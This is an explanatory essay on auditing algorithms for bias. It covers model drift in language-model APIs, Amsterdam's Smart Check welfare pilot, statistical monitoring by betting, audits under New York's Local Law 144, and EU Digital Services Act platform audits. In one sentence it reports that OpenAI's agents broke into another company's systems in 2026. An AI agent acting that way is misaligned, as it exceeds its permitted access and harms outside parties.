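A deployer that builds its tool on another company's language model doesn't control when the model changes. Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, ran the same fairness audit in September 2025, September 2026 and October 2026, using a total of 248,400 requests. The requests asked models from five providers whether to invest in a start-up, and how much, varying only the founder's name and university.

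Within a year, the providers had retired two of the four models audited in 2025 and withdrawn a third from the service Facchini used to reach it. The fourth was still available under the same name but had a significantly different pattern of bias. It still favoured founders from elite universities, but only about four fifths as much as before. The successors to the other models also favoured them, by different amounts.

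Facchini distinguishes version drift, in which the provider changes how it runs a model, from product drift, in which the model's name comes to refer to a different model or to none. Providers promised between zero and six months' notice of changes, but gave less than they had promised in the two cases Facchini could check.

In this experiment, the direction of the bias carried over to the next model more reliably than its size. A hospital could reasonably assume that a new model shares its predecessor's known bias until somebody tests it, but it shouldn't reuse the old figure for its size. This may not apply to every kind of bias, since Facchini studied one invented task, and a preference for famous universities may be unusually common in the text that all these models learn from.

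Other researchers have found larger changes. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that Kirgis and others tested ChatGPT-5 twice under the same model name, two months apart, and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. Smaller differences may be chance, because a language model can answer the same question differently each time. In *Test Before You Deploy* (2026), a database function passed every test with Claude Sonnet 4 one day and failed one test the next. A hidden update or ordinary variation could explain the change.

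A cheap test can detect such updates. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, sent models the single letter "x" and asked for one token in reply, along with the probabilities the model gave to the most likely tokens. These probabilities fluctuate a little even when nothing has changed, so the researchers averaged the probabilities from several replies on each of two dates and measured the distance between the averages. They then shuffled the replies between the dates many times to see how often chance alone would produce a distance that large.

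In experiments, the method could detect a single step of extra training. Hourly checks of 189 live services over more than four months found 9 likely changes across 14 services at one hosting company, Fireworks. Checking hourly would cost about $0.14 a year per model, compared with $146 and $332 for two older methods. But fewer than a quarter of the services the researchers could reach on a large marketplace reveal the probabilities the method needs, and a detected change might have nothing to do with fairness. The method is best used to tell an auditor when to test again.

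### Amsterdam's welfare pilot

Amsterdam tested its Smart Check system for bias before launch, corrected it and still found bias in live use. The city began designing the system in 2019 to choose which welfare applications staff should investigate. According to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), the model was trained on 3,400 past investigations. It used 15 inputs, such as a person's assets and previous benefits, and left out sex, age and nationality. The city's main test of fairness was whether the model wrongly flagged the same share of each group.

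Staff first ran the model on past applications, with no consequences for the applicants. It was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one, and 14 per cent more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city also examined its caseworkers' decisions, which is unusual, and found that the caseworkers wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often.

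The city then changed how much each past case counted in training. Among people whose applications had deserved investigation, it gave less weight to those with a non-Western nationality and more to those with a Western one. Among the others, it did the reverse. In a repeat of the test, the retrained model wrongly flagged almost the same share of each nationality group.

In mid-2023 Amsterdam ran nearly 1,600 live welfare applications through the model. This time the model was 22 per cent more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and it wrongly flagged Dutch nationals more often than others, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. It also sent more people for investigation than caseworkers had, and was hardly better at picking those who warranted it.

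The cause is still unclear. More than half of the training cases had deserved investigation, but caseworkers had flagged only about 7 per cent of people, so Lighthouse Reports suspects that the cut-off was too low. This could explain the extra investigations but not why the bias changed direction. Chance may have contributed. For example, if the model had wrongly flagged 20 per cent of 800 women and 16.4 per cent of 800 men, women would have been 22 per cent more likely to be wrongly flagged, but the 95 per cent confidence interval for the gap would just include zero.

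The city official in charge of social affairs stopped the pilot in November 2023, although the project's manager had wanted about another year of testing. According to the Pulitzer Center, the city put the cost at roughly €535,000, including €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte. The city went back to relying on caseworkers, although its own analysis had found them biased too. Stopping was reasonable because the model hadn't proved more accurate or clearly fairer, but the city still had to deal with its caseworkers' bias.

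The live monitoring revealed the problem within months. The public record is less up to date. The Dutch Algorithm Register's entry *Researchworthiness*, last edited in September 2025, lists Smart Check as out of use but still includes the claim that it treats groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics.

### A monitoring scheme

The hospital could monitor its hiring tool in four steps:

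1. Log every application, with the tool's version, the inputs, the score, the cut-off and the decision. If the impact ratio falls from 0.90 to 0.76, the hospital can then run last year's applications through this year's tool. If they still give 0.90, the applicants have changed and not the tool.
2. Wait for outcomes. A nurse's first annual review comes a year after she starts, so the six months for which the AI Act will require deployers to keep logs is too short. The hospital could also interview a few rejected applicants at random, to learn something about the people the tool turns down.
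3. Track results by group. Selection rates are available at once, while error rates have to wait for the outcomes. Error rates also need more applicants, because, as Pitsiorlas and colleagues note, a test of how the tool treats capable people can use only the capable ones.
4. Set an alarm, and decide beforehand who must respond and whether they can switch the tool off. *SMART*, a proposed format for documenting clinical AI, gives an example with quarterly reviews and a full retest if the AUC falls below 0.72 or the share of patients with the condition shifts by more than 10 per cent.

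Few organisations seem to re-evaluate their systems. *From Algorithm to Bedside*, a guide for clinicians, states that most clinical AI tools in use are never systematically re-evaluated, and that this work is rarely funded.

### False alarms and auditing by betting

Repeated checks raise the risk of a false alarm, just as testing many measures at once does. If an auditor tests each month's applicants separately, with a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm each time, a fair tool has a 46 per cent chance of triggering at least one in a year. If she instead adds each month's results to the earlier ones and retests the total, the risk grows more slowly, to about 19 per cent after ten checks. But it keeps growing, and any fair tool will eventually trigger a false alarm if she keeps testing.

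An anytime-valid test keeps the total risk below 5 per cent however often she looks and whenever she stops. *Auditing Fairness by Betting* (2023) describes one as a game. A sceptic starts with €1 and bets that the tool favours men. In each round she sees the result for one man and one woman, counting selection as 1 and rejection as 0. If she stakes 20 per cent of her money each time, her wealth changes as follows:

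new wealth = old wealth × (1 + 0.2 × (man's result − woman's result))

For each pair, the sceptic gains 20 per cent if the tool selects only the man, loses 20 per cent if it selects only the woman, and otherwise keeps what she has. If the tool selects men and women at the same rate, gains and losses are equally likely, so she can't expect to make money. If she starts with €1, a theorem called Ville's inequality then limits the chance that her wealth will *ever* reach €20 to 1 in 20, so the auditor can check it every day and raise the alarm at €20. The sceptic may also change her stake as she learns, provided she sets it before seeing the next result.

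With selection rates of 0.50 and 0.38, the sceptic would typically reach €20 after about 210 pairs of applicants. But the hospital's tool already had a gap of 0.05 when it passed its audit, so a test for *any* gap would eventually raise the alarm even without drift. The method can allow for a tolerated gap by subtracting it from the difference in each round. With the best fixed stake, a tolerance of 0.05 would raise the typical number of pairs to about 600, and a tolerance of 0.10 would raise it to more than 7,000, because any test needs many pairs to distinguish a gap of 0.12 from one of 0.10.

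A long period in which the tool is fair also delays the alarm if it later becomes unfair. After 300 pairs from a tool that selected half of each group, a sceptic who staked 20 per cent of her money on each pair would typically have 5 cents left of her initial €1. If the selection rates then changed to 0.50 and 0.38, she would need about 430 more pairs to raise the alarm, compared with 210 if she had started with €1 at the time of the change. The auditor can reduce the delay by dividing the €1 among several sceptics who start betting in different months, and monitoring their combined wealth.

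### Yearly, event-triggered and continuous audits

New York's hiring law requires a new audit every year. Facchini would instead require one when the model changes, and would oblige providers to announce changes and label every response with the model version that produced it. A third option is continuous monitoring.

| When to audit | What it would probably catch | What it could miss | Main costs |
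|---|---|---|---|
| Once a year | Slow changes, like the gaps in the surgical models | The jump in sepsis alerts, until months later; a model replaced the week after the audit | One full audit a year |
| After each change to the system | New models, filters and cut-offs | Changes in who applies; updates that nobody announces | A test for every update |
| Continuously | Sudden and slow changes in whatever it tracks | Harms that nobody tracks; changes affecting small groups | Keeping logs, collecting outcomes, investigating alarms |

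An audit after each change to the tool would not have detected the fall in the impact ratio from 0.90 to 0.76, because the tool stayed the same. It would also have missed the surge in sepsis alerts, which a daily count of alerts revealed within weeks. But a continuous check of selection rates might need months of data to show the effect of a new model, while a tester could compare the old and new versions on the same applications in an afternoon.

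Combining these approaches makes the most sense. The hospital could count selections by group every month, rerun a fixed set of applications after every update, and commission a full audit whenever either check raises concern, and at least once a year. Methods that need fewer queries, such as the one by Hartmann and colleagues, make the tests easier to repeat.

A single hospital may still have too few applicants for monthly counts to be very useful. If ten men apply each month, collecting 210 pairs would take 21 months, and the developer will probably have updated the tool by then. Twenty such hospitals could have an answer in about a month if they pooled their counts.

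## What New York's compulsory hiring audits have shown

New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, was the first law to require bias audits of commercial algorithms. Yearly audits can reveal bias only if employers commission them, auditors use real data and someone publishes the results. So far, most employers have not published an audit, and the existing audits provide little information about how a particular employer's tool treats applicants.

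### What Local Law 144 requires

The law covers software that uses machine learning, statistics or similar techniques to "substantially assist or replace" human judgement in hiring or promotion. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which enforces the law, defined that phrase narrowly. A tool counts only if the employer does one of three things:

- relies on the tool's output alone
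- gives the output more weight than any other criterion
- uses the output to overrule other conclusions, including a recruiter's.

The law covers the hospital's hiring tool if the hospital automatically rejects every nurse who scores below 0.6, but not if a recruiter reads every application and treats the score as one of several equally important factors. The hospital decides which description fits, and outsiders have no formal way to challenge its decision.

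An employer that uses a covered tool must hire an independent auditor every year, post a summary of the results on its website, and tell applicants that it uses the tool, according to the law firm DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Applicants can ask for another selection process, but the employer doesn't have to offer one unless another law requires it. Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

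The auditor reports impact ratios by sex and race. For a tool that returns scores, the law replaces the selection rate with a "scoring rate", the share of a group that scores above the median for the whole sample. That median may be far from the employer's cut-off. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 52 of the men and 48 of the women score above the median. The hospital would publish an impact ratio of 0.48/0.52 = 0.92. If it interviews only the top 20 scorers, and 14 of those are men and 6 are women, the impact ratio for interviews is 0.06/0.14 = 0.43.

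Local Law 144 sets no minimum impact ratio. An employer that publishes a ratio of 0.3 can keep using the tool under that law, although other laws against discrimination still apply.

### Few audits, and no way to count violations

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues recruited 155 Cornell University students to look for audits and notices as a job applicant would. In autumn 2023 the students searched the websites of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each. They and the researchers found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Among the 267 employers with open jobs in New York, 14 had posted an audit and 12 had posted a notice.

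The sample was mostly employers that hire Cornell graduates, so the findings may not apply to shops and restaurants. The students also didn't submit applications, so they would have missed any notice that an employer sends only to applicants.

The other 373 employers didn't necessarily break the law. Wright and colleagues list seven possible reasons for a missing document. The employer may not use such a tool, may never have heard of the law, or may have decided that its tool isn't covered. It may still be looking for an auditor. It may have kept its audit secret, sent its notices by email, or posted everything on a page that's hard to find. Some of these are legal and some aren't, and an outsider can't tell which applies. The researchers call this "null compliance". They could count the employers that complied, but they couldn't calculate a compliance rate, because nobody knows how many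 employers the law covers.

When the researchers wrote to employers, 23 of the 26 that replied said the law didn't apply to them. One company said it uses these tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in New York. Another had posted an audit but argued in a long disclaimer that the law didn't cover its tool.

There is decent evidence that some employers withhold bad results. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published reports were below 0.8, the threshold in the four-fifths rule. But auditors whom Groves and colleagues interviewed for a companion study thought that many tools on the market, perhaps most, have ratios below it. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. One employer took down a report that contained ratios below 0.8, though it may have done so because it had stopped using the tool.

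Wright and colleagues point out that withholding an audit can be safer for an employer, because a rejected applicant who sues could use a published ratio of 0.7 as evidence. They put the maximum fine at $547,500 a year and argue that a discrimination case could cost much more. I would put more weight on the small chance of being fined. The one settlement they cite, with a company whose software automatically rejected older applicants, was for $365,000, less than the maximum fine.

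### What the published audits contain

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, tried to collect every audit published under the law by early November 2024. The city keeps no central register, and some employers had replaced an old audit with a new one at the same web address, so the search took six people hundreds of hours. They found 44 reports containing 116 audits, each covering one tool and one type of job. Only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023 had a successor in 2024, although an employer that had stopped using its tool wouldn't need one.

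| What the researchers looked for | Share |
|---|---|
| Audits with at least one impact ratio below 0.8 | 53% |
| Audits with at least one impact ratio above 1 | 54% |
| Audits missing the race or sex of some applicants | 83% |
| Audits with no date of first use for the tool | 86% |
| Audits that don't identify the job | 62% |
| Reports based on real applicants | 75% |
| Reports based on test data | 16% |
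| Reports that don't make clear which they used | 9% |

The first row seems to contradict the earlier study, in which hardly any ratios were below 0.8. Most of the difference arises because the earlier study counted individual ratios, while the first row counts whole audits. An audit contains many ratios, and a single low one puts it in the 53 per cent. Distributing the earlier study's nine low ratios at random among its 13 distinct reports would give about half of the reports at least one.

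All the low ratios behind the 53 per cent figure came from comparisons by race, or by race and sex together. Some groups in these comparisons are small, so chance matters more, and the figure does not mean that half the tools discriminate. Comparisons of men and women as a whole produced no low ratios. In 41 per cent of the sets of results with a low ratio, a non-white group did worse than a white one. The rest showed no clear pattern.

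Ratios above 1 shouldn't exist, because the law tells auditors to divide by the selection rate of the most selected group. They appear mainly because auditors disagree about which groups are eligible to be the comparison group. That choice can change the result considerably. Suppose a small group has a selection rate of 0.6, the largest group has 0.5, and Black applicants have 0.42. Dividing by 0.6 gives Black applicants an impact ratio of 0.70, but an auditor who rules out the small group as the comparison divides by 0.5 and gets 0.84.

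A bigger problem is that audits can use pooled data. According to the National Law Review, an employer can rely on an audit that combines applicants from many employers using the same tool, provided the employer has given the auditor its own data or has never used the tool. Suppose the hospital's tool selects 50 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women, a ratio of 0.6. The auditor pools these applicants with 2,000 men and 2,000 women from other employers, where the tool selects half of each group. The combined rates are 1,050/2,100 = 0.50 for men and 1,030/2,100 = 0.49 for women, so the hospital can post a ratio of 0.98.

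Gerchick and colleagues found that readers usually couldn't tell how much of an audit's data came from the employer that posted it. JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington all posted audits of HireVue tools that seemed to contain results from the same analyses.

Auditors may use test data when there are too few real applicants for a statistically significant audit. The law sets few requirements for test data. In at least one audit, the auditor produced the applicants' scores with a random number generator. Random scores are unrelated to sex or race, so with enough of them every impact ratio will be close to 1, however biased the real tool is. Another set of test data gave exactly the same selection rate for every group.

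Companies have nonetheless used these audits to vouch for their products, which is the audit washing that sceptics warn about. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features "are not influenced by any biases", but the public version omitted the number of applicants in each group. One auditor said tools had "passed" even where it didn't know the race or sex of most applicants. The researchers found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool on anything.

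### Applicants of unknown sex or race

Applicants don't have to state their sex or race, and many don't. The law requires the auditor to report how many people it left out for this reason, but not to work out how they could change the result. Gerchick and colleagues did this by calculating the lowest and highest possible selection rate for each group. If x people are of unknown sex and all of them might be women, then:

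women selected/(women who applied + x) ≤ women's selection rate ≤ (women selected + x)/(women who applied + x)

Suppose the tool selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, and 25 more applicants didn't give their sex. The auditor would leave out the 25 and publish an impact ratio of 0.8. If all 25 are women and the tool rejected every one of them, the women's selection rate is 40/125 = 0.32. If it selected all 25, the rate is 65/125 = 0.52. Dividing by the men's rate of 0.5 gives an impact ratio anywhere from 0.64 to 1.04.

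The range is much wider for small groups. If the auditor knows of only five Native Hawaiian applicants, two of whom the tool selected, the same 25 people of unknown race could put that group's ratio anywhere from 0.13 to 1.8.

Across the audits that gave enough information, 70 per cent of impact ratios could have been below 0.8 on this calculation. The researchers admit that the missing applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. When they assumed that the missing applicants were split between groups in the same proportions as the rest, the figure fell to 28 per cent. In the hiring example, about 12 of the 25 would then be women, and the range would narrow to 0.71 to 0.93. Even the 28 per cent is only the share of ratios that could be below 0.8, because the calculation still assumes that the tool rejected every missing member of the group.

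Auditors could do better than this without learning anyone's sex, because the employer knows what the tool decided about the 25. If it selected 10 of them and all 25 are women, the women's rate is 50/125 = 0.40 and the ratio is exactly 0.8. If the 25 include both men and women, the ratio still has a range of possible values. For this reason, Gerchick and colleagues want auditors to publish the selection rate of people with unknown demographics.

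### The Comptroller's review

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies in the state, published a review of how DCWP had enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025. DLA Piper reports that the Comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective". DCWP had found one problem when it checked the published audits of 32 companies, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations among the same companies.

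Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the potential violations concerned the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and whether the company had posted the results properly. They write for DCI Consulting Group, which sells these audits and produced a fifth of the reports in Gerchick and colleagues' collection. They also report that DCWP took the 32 companies from lists of employers with published audits, compiled by Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union. The count of 17 is probably a poor guide to overall compliance, because neither check included employers that had published nothing.

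DCWP mostly waited for complaints, and it received only two about hiring tools in the whole period, according to Hoodline (2026), a local news site. An applicant who doesn't know that software rejected her has no reason to complain, and those who wanted to complain could have trouble reaching DCWP. When the Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's 311 helpline, 75 per cent of the calls never reached the agency. One caller was told to complain to the employer that had supposedly broken the law.

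The agency had never been keen on the job. Its commissioner at the time told the city council that DCWP was "not a subject matter expert in artificial intelligence or discrimination issues" and had received no new resources to make up for this (Mayuga, 2025, *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*). In its reply to the Comptroller, DCWP said it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. It fully accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations, including better handling of complaints and more use of the city's technology office. It declined to look for violations that nobody had complained about, to study why there were so few complaints, or to fully investigate the potential violations the Comptroller had found.

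### Enforcement in 2026

DCWP has since become more aggressive, though mainly in areas other than hiring. Zohran Mamdani became mayor in January 2026 and appointed Samuel Levine, who had run consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. The first priorities were hidden fees and hard-to-cancel subscriptions, according to Gibson Dunn's *New York City DCWP Adopts Aggressive Enforcement Posture Under New Leadership* (2026). In an autumn speech, Levine set out an AI strategy that emphasises enforcing existing laws, as The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reported in October. The agency now has more money and staff and a new research and analytics division, and WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) advises companies to list the automated hiring tools they use before DCWP contacts them.

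The rules have hardly changed. In the summer of 2026, DCWP's rules page, *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)*, still showed the version that took effect in July 2023. New York City Council's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) requires a study of how such tools affect the city's own employees but doesn't change what employers must do. According to Hoodline, a council bill from the spring would create an office to take complaints about AI and recommend enforcement.

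### Design, enforcement or auditing itself

The law's design seems to explain most of the problems in the published audits. Gerchick and colleagues attribute only a small part of them to rule-breaking. An auditor can legally pool data from many employers, use the median score as the cutoff and leave out any group that makes up less than 2 per cent of the sample. Perfect enforcement would have produced more audits of this kind, and a nurse who read one still wouldn't know how the hospital's hiring tool treats women.

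Weak enforcement is a better explanation for how few audits there are. The employer's discretion stops outsiders from identifying violations, but a regulator can ask an employer how it uses its scores. Wright and colleagues wrote that the law gives DCWP no power to investigate on its own initiative. The Comptroller disagreed, and Timko and Schmidt report that the law allows proactive enforcement but that DCWP rarely used it. If the Comptroller is right, DCWP could have questioned fifty large employers to get a rough idea of how many the law covers. A better-funded agency is now enforcing almost unchanged rules, so the next year or two should show whether enforcement was the main obstacle. If it was, many more employers will publish audits, but if most correctly reply that the law doesn't cover them, the main obstacle was the law's definition of what it covers.

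New York's experience is much weaker evidence against auditing in general. The law requires only one kind of figure, often calculated from data that have little to do with the employer, and auditors told Groves and colleagues that they struggled to get the data they needed. By contrast, the audit of Dutch student grant checks used real records of every step and found where the bias arose. But New York's experience does support the sceptics' view that companies shouldn't control their own audits. The employer decides whether the law applies, hires the auditor and, in practice, decides whether anyone sees the result.

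Nobody knows whether the law has reduced discrimination. It may have reduced the use of hiring software, since some employers have avoided it even without enforcement, according to Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024). That would mean fewer biased decisions by software, but the recruiters who decide instead may be more or less biased, and the law doesn't require audits of them.

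### Proposed repairs

Both teams of researchers want to fix the law rather than repeal it. These are their main proposals.

| Problem | Proposed repair | Who proposes it |
|---|---|---|
| Employers decide whether the law covers them | Cover any system that turns applicants' data into a score or ranking, however the employer uses it | Wright and colleagues |
| Audits are hard to find and old ones disappear | A public register, a standard format, and a duty to keep old audits online | Gerchick and colleagues; Wright and colleagues want the register and format |
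| Pooled data and the median hide what an employer's tool does | Explain where the data came from, and report disparities across the whole range of scores | Gerchick and colleagues |
| Many applicants are of unknown sex or race | Report their selection rate and the resulting bounds | Gerchick and colleagues |
| Audits cover only sex and race | Add characteristics such as age, disability and pregnancy | Gerchick and colleagues |
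| A low ratio has no consequences | Set a minimum impact ratio | Wright and colleagues |
| Applicants can't compare the tool with a recruiter | Publish figures for the human alternative too | Wright and colleagues |
| Employers can skip the audit | Make them register one before they use the tool, with clear penalties | Gerchick and colleagues |

Gerchick and colleagues also want deeper access for auditors, guidelines for when an auditor may say a tool has passed, and the names of the people at each company responsible for acting on the results.

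The register would cost little and is hard to object to, but the minimum ratio is more doubtful. Wright and colleagues concede that any minimum would be arbitrary and blunt, and a small hospital with a fair tool could fall below it by chance. A minimum would also give employers a stronger reason to pool their data or choose a convenient comparison group, so the city should tighten the rules on data before setting one.

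Changing the scope probably matters most, because several of the other repairs depend on it. If the hospital can still decide that its tool is exempt, it has no audit to register, and a nurse can't infer anything from the hospital's absence from the register.

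## What audits of online platforms and frontier AI developers have shown

New York requires auditors to report one kind of figure, while the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires them to judge compliance with dozens of legal duties. Article 37 requires every online platform or search engine with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to pay an independent auditor once a year to check its practices, including how it handles illegal content, recommendations, advertising and children's safety. Auditors have finished two rounds and part of a third. They have found many breaches of procedural duties, such as late replies to people who report illegal posts, but have established very little about how recommendation algorithms behave.

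Companies that build the most advanced AI models have mostly decided when to give outsiders access. In the summer of 2026, for example, OpenAI invited three researchers to investigate after its agents broke into another company's systems.

### How a platform audit works

The auditor rates compliance with each duty as "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative", and one negative rating makes the overall opinion negative. If a rating isn't "positive", the auditor recommends changes. The platform must then publish what it will do about them, or why it won't act.

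Most auditors in the first round followed ISAE 3000, an international standard for assurance work other than audits of past accounts. Solarova and colleagues list the five ways of gathering evidence that it takes from financial auditing. Suppose an auditor is checking Article 38, which requires platforms to offer at least one way of recommending content that doesn't rely on profiling the user. She could use:

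- Inspection: reading the policy, settings or code for that option
- Observation: watching an employee switch it on
- Inquiry: asking the managers responsible how it works
- Confirmation: getting corroboration from a third party, such as a contractor who maintains the option
- Re-performance: carrying out the platform's procedure herself to see whether it works as documented.

These methods suit a ledger or an approval process, where a control that works today will probably work tomorrow unless somebody changes it. They can show that the switch for turning off profiling exists, but to find out whether it works, the auditor would have to give several simulated users different histories, switch profiling off for all of them and check whether their feeds still reflected those histories. The auditor would also have to repeat the test, because platforms keep retraining their models.

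The Commission's regulation on DSA audits allows such tests. It counts experiments on algorithmic systems as tests and requires auditors to justify their sample sizes, according to *Doing Audits Right?* (Sekwenz, Gsenger and colleagues, 2025). But according to Holznagel, in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, tests are compulsory only where the auditor still has "reasonable doubts" after other checks. An auditor whose other checks are superficial may have no such doubts, and so may not have to run any tests.

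This approach can miss problems. Campaigners had complained that Facebook's non-profiling option did not stay on after users chose it, but EY, the accounting firm that audited Facebook, didn't mention this. By contrast, even a little testing can reveal errors. X told its first auditor, FTI Consulting, that its form for reporting illegal content was available only in the EU. FTI tried the form and found that it worked worldwide, as it noted in X's *Independent Audit Article 37 of Regulation (EU) 2022/2065 (Digital Services Act)* (2024). The form's wider availability didn't break the law, but X had described its own system incorrectly.

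### The first two rounds

The first audit reports under the Digital Services Act (DSA) came out in late 2024 and covered 19 services. Albert's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* reports that EY, Deloitte and KPMG carried out 17 of those audits. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) compares the first round of audits with the second.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
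|---|---|---|
| Audit reports | 19 | 23 |
| Overall opinions that were negative | 84% | 83% |
| Conclusions on single duties: positive | 72% | 79% |
| Positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Negative | 11% | 6% |

Auditors rarely failed platforms on any particular duty, but most platforms failed overall because failing one duty is enough to fail the whole audit. If a platform had 60 duties and an independent 6 per cent chance of failing each, it would fail at least one about 98 per cent of the time. Readers can therefore learn almost nothing from the overall opinion about how well a platform is doing.

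The fall in negative conclusions overstates the improvement. The three shares for each year add up to 100 per cent, so they leave out duties on which the auditor reached no conclusion. If an auditor declines to judge a duty on which the previous auditor reached a negative conclusion, the share of negative conclusions falls. Four platforms were also new to the second round. KPMG has an interest in the subject because it audits platforms itself.

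Auditors found fault most often where a duty was concrete. In 2025, 43 per cent of their conclusions were negative on the duty to tell people promptly what a platform had decided about a reported post and how to appeal. On the vaguer duty to reduce "systemic risks", such as harm to elections or public health, only 9 per cent were negative. On this duty, 43 per cent were positive with comments, and auditors reached no conclusion in 17 per cent of cases.

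No platform received a negative conclusion on recommender systems in 2025, whereas between 13 and 25 per cent had the year before, depending on the duty. These duties are modest. A platform has to describe the main factors behind its recommendations and offer some choice, and auditors still complained that many platforms said too little about how they weigh those factors. Auditors checked at least some results directly, because no platform's internal controls were good enough to rely on alone, but these checks fall well short of vouching for the algorithm. In the first round, EY declined to give any assurance on "the design, operation, and monitoring of the algorithmic systems" at YouTube, and Holznagel found similar statements from KPMG and Deloitte.

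The results are also a poor guide to which platforms are dangerous. In 2025 Stripchat, a pornography site, was the only service with a fully positive opinion, and Wikipedia had the highest share of negative results.

### The same duty, judged differently

Solarova and colleagues compared how auditors in the first round had checked three duties at four large platforms.

| Duty | YouTube (EY) | Facebook and Instagram (EY) | TikTok (KPMG) |
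|---|---|---|---|
| Let users change how the platform recommends content | Compared recommendations before and after a change | Checked that the option was there and easy to reach | Couldn't confirm that the options had worked throughout the year |
| Show minors no adverts based on profiling | Said YouTube could tell minors from adults with "reasonable accuracy", without a figure | Accepted the age that users give; Meta shows no adverts to users it identifies as minors | Gave no conclusion on the wider duty to protect minors, so didn't examine how TikTok works out ages |
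| Don't target adverts using sensitive data, such as health | Checked that advertisers could choose only from permitted categories | Pointed to contracts that make the data's controller responsible for it | Checked that software blocked forbidden keywords |

None of the checks in the last row would detect an advertiser who reached people with diabetes by targeting a seemingly harmless interest that many of them share. The standard used for Meta would also count a child who lies about her age as an adult.

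EY audited both YouTube and Meta, so the auditors' different methods can't explain all the differences. Solarova and colleagues also noticed that KPMG, which admitted what it couldn't establish, reached conclusions less favorable to the platform than EY, which made claims it hadn't backed up. If that pattern holds, platforms have a reason to prefer auditors who admit fewer limitations. However, the researchers saw only the public versions of the reports, and the confidential annexes may describe better tests.

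Some of the inconsistency comes from letting each company define its own duties. EY and Meta agreed in their contract that EY wouldn't interpret the law. Holznagel reports that Facebook defined "timely" handling of complaints as 72 hours. It also decided that a user "frequently" posts illegal content after seven infringements in a year, which leads to a 24-hour block. EY then checked Facebook against these definitions. Holznagel thinks auditors should interpret the law themselves, even if they disagree with one another. This seems right, because otherwise a platform can pass by setting itself an easy standard. Publishing the definitions is still useful, since the Commission can now reject a bad one.

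### No conclusion where the Commission was investigating

In the first round of audits, EY reached no conclusion on 14 of Facebook's duties, and KPMG skipped 6 of TikTok's. The European Commission was investigating the platforms over these duties, and the auditors argued that it might have evidence they hadn't seen. As a result, four services (Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and AliExpress) got no conclusion on their main duties to assess and reduce systemic risks. The European Contact Group, a coalition of large accounting firms, recommends that auditors not reach conclusions on duties the Commission is investigating.

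The argument is weak because an auditor can always state what her own evidence shows and add that the Commission may know more. Holznagel finds nothing in Article 37 that allows auditors to leave such gaps, and EY said that Facebook had cooperated fully. Albert suspects that the audit firms fear legal trouble if the Commission later contradicts them. Auditors withheld judgement on the duties most in doubt. The Commission has since fined AliExpress €550 million over illegal, unsafe or counterfeit goods.

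### How X replaced a critical auditor

The Commission opened proceedings against X in December 2023, but FTI Consulting, which audited X, still judged the duties under investigation. It was the only first-round auditor to give negative conclusions on systemic risk. It found that X hadn't properly assessed how its recommendations, moderation and advertising contributed to risks. X said it had separately assessed risks from its use of data, but couldn't produce that assessment. FTI also found that X seemed to enforce its rules differently for verified accounts and those with many followers.

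X declined to carry out FTI's recommendations on systemic risk, arguing that the Commission might reach a different view. It then hired BDO, a member of the European Contact Group. Of the 19 services in the first round, only X and AliExpress changed auditors for the second.

BDO's *X's Digital Services Act (DSA) Report* (2025) covers 75 duties. BDO gave no conclusion on the 10 that the European Commission was investigating. For another 14, X reported that no relevant case had come up in the ten months of the audit, so BDO looked only at how X had designed its process. One of these was the duty to suspend users who frequently post manifestly illegal content. Either nobody on X did this during that time or X never applied the rule, which would call for very different conclusions. BDO's conclusions on the remaining 51 duties were all positive or positive with comments.

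BDO still gave X a negative overall opinion because it treated the 10 missing conclusions as a reason to fail the platform. In the same situation, EY gave no overall opinion on Facebook or Instagram.

The Commission fined X in December 2025, partly for its archive of adverts and its obstruction of researchers. BDO, which had replaced FTI as X's auditor, had given no conclusion on either, whereas FTI had published criticism. We can't be sure that X changed auditors because of FTI's findings, and some EU rules require companies to rotate auditors.

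### The third round

Platforms began publishing the 2026 reports in late November, and some were still missing on 1 December. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) found that most companies now compare their child protection measures with guidelines the Commission issued in July 2025. The guidelines give auditors a firmer standard than the company's own definitions.

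FTI now audits Pornhub, which again refused to verify every visitor's age, arguing that this would push people to less safe sites and threaten adults' privacy. FTI rejected that argument and rated the company non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year running. A platform can therefore keep a critical auditor without acting on its findings.

### Researchers' access to data

Besides the right to public data, Article 40 of the DSA lets researchers vetted by national authorities apply for data that isn't public. The detailed rules for these applications took effect only on 29 October 2025, after the period covered by the second round of audits. Auditors could therefore check little more than whether a platform had prepared a procedure for requests, and they marked these duties as not applicable for about half of the services. The 2026 audits are the first to cover the new rules.

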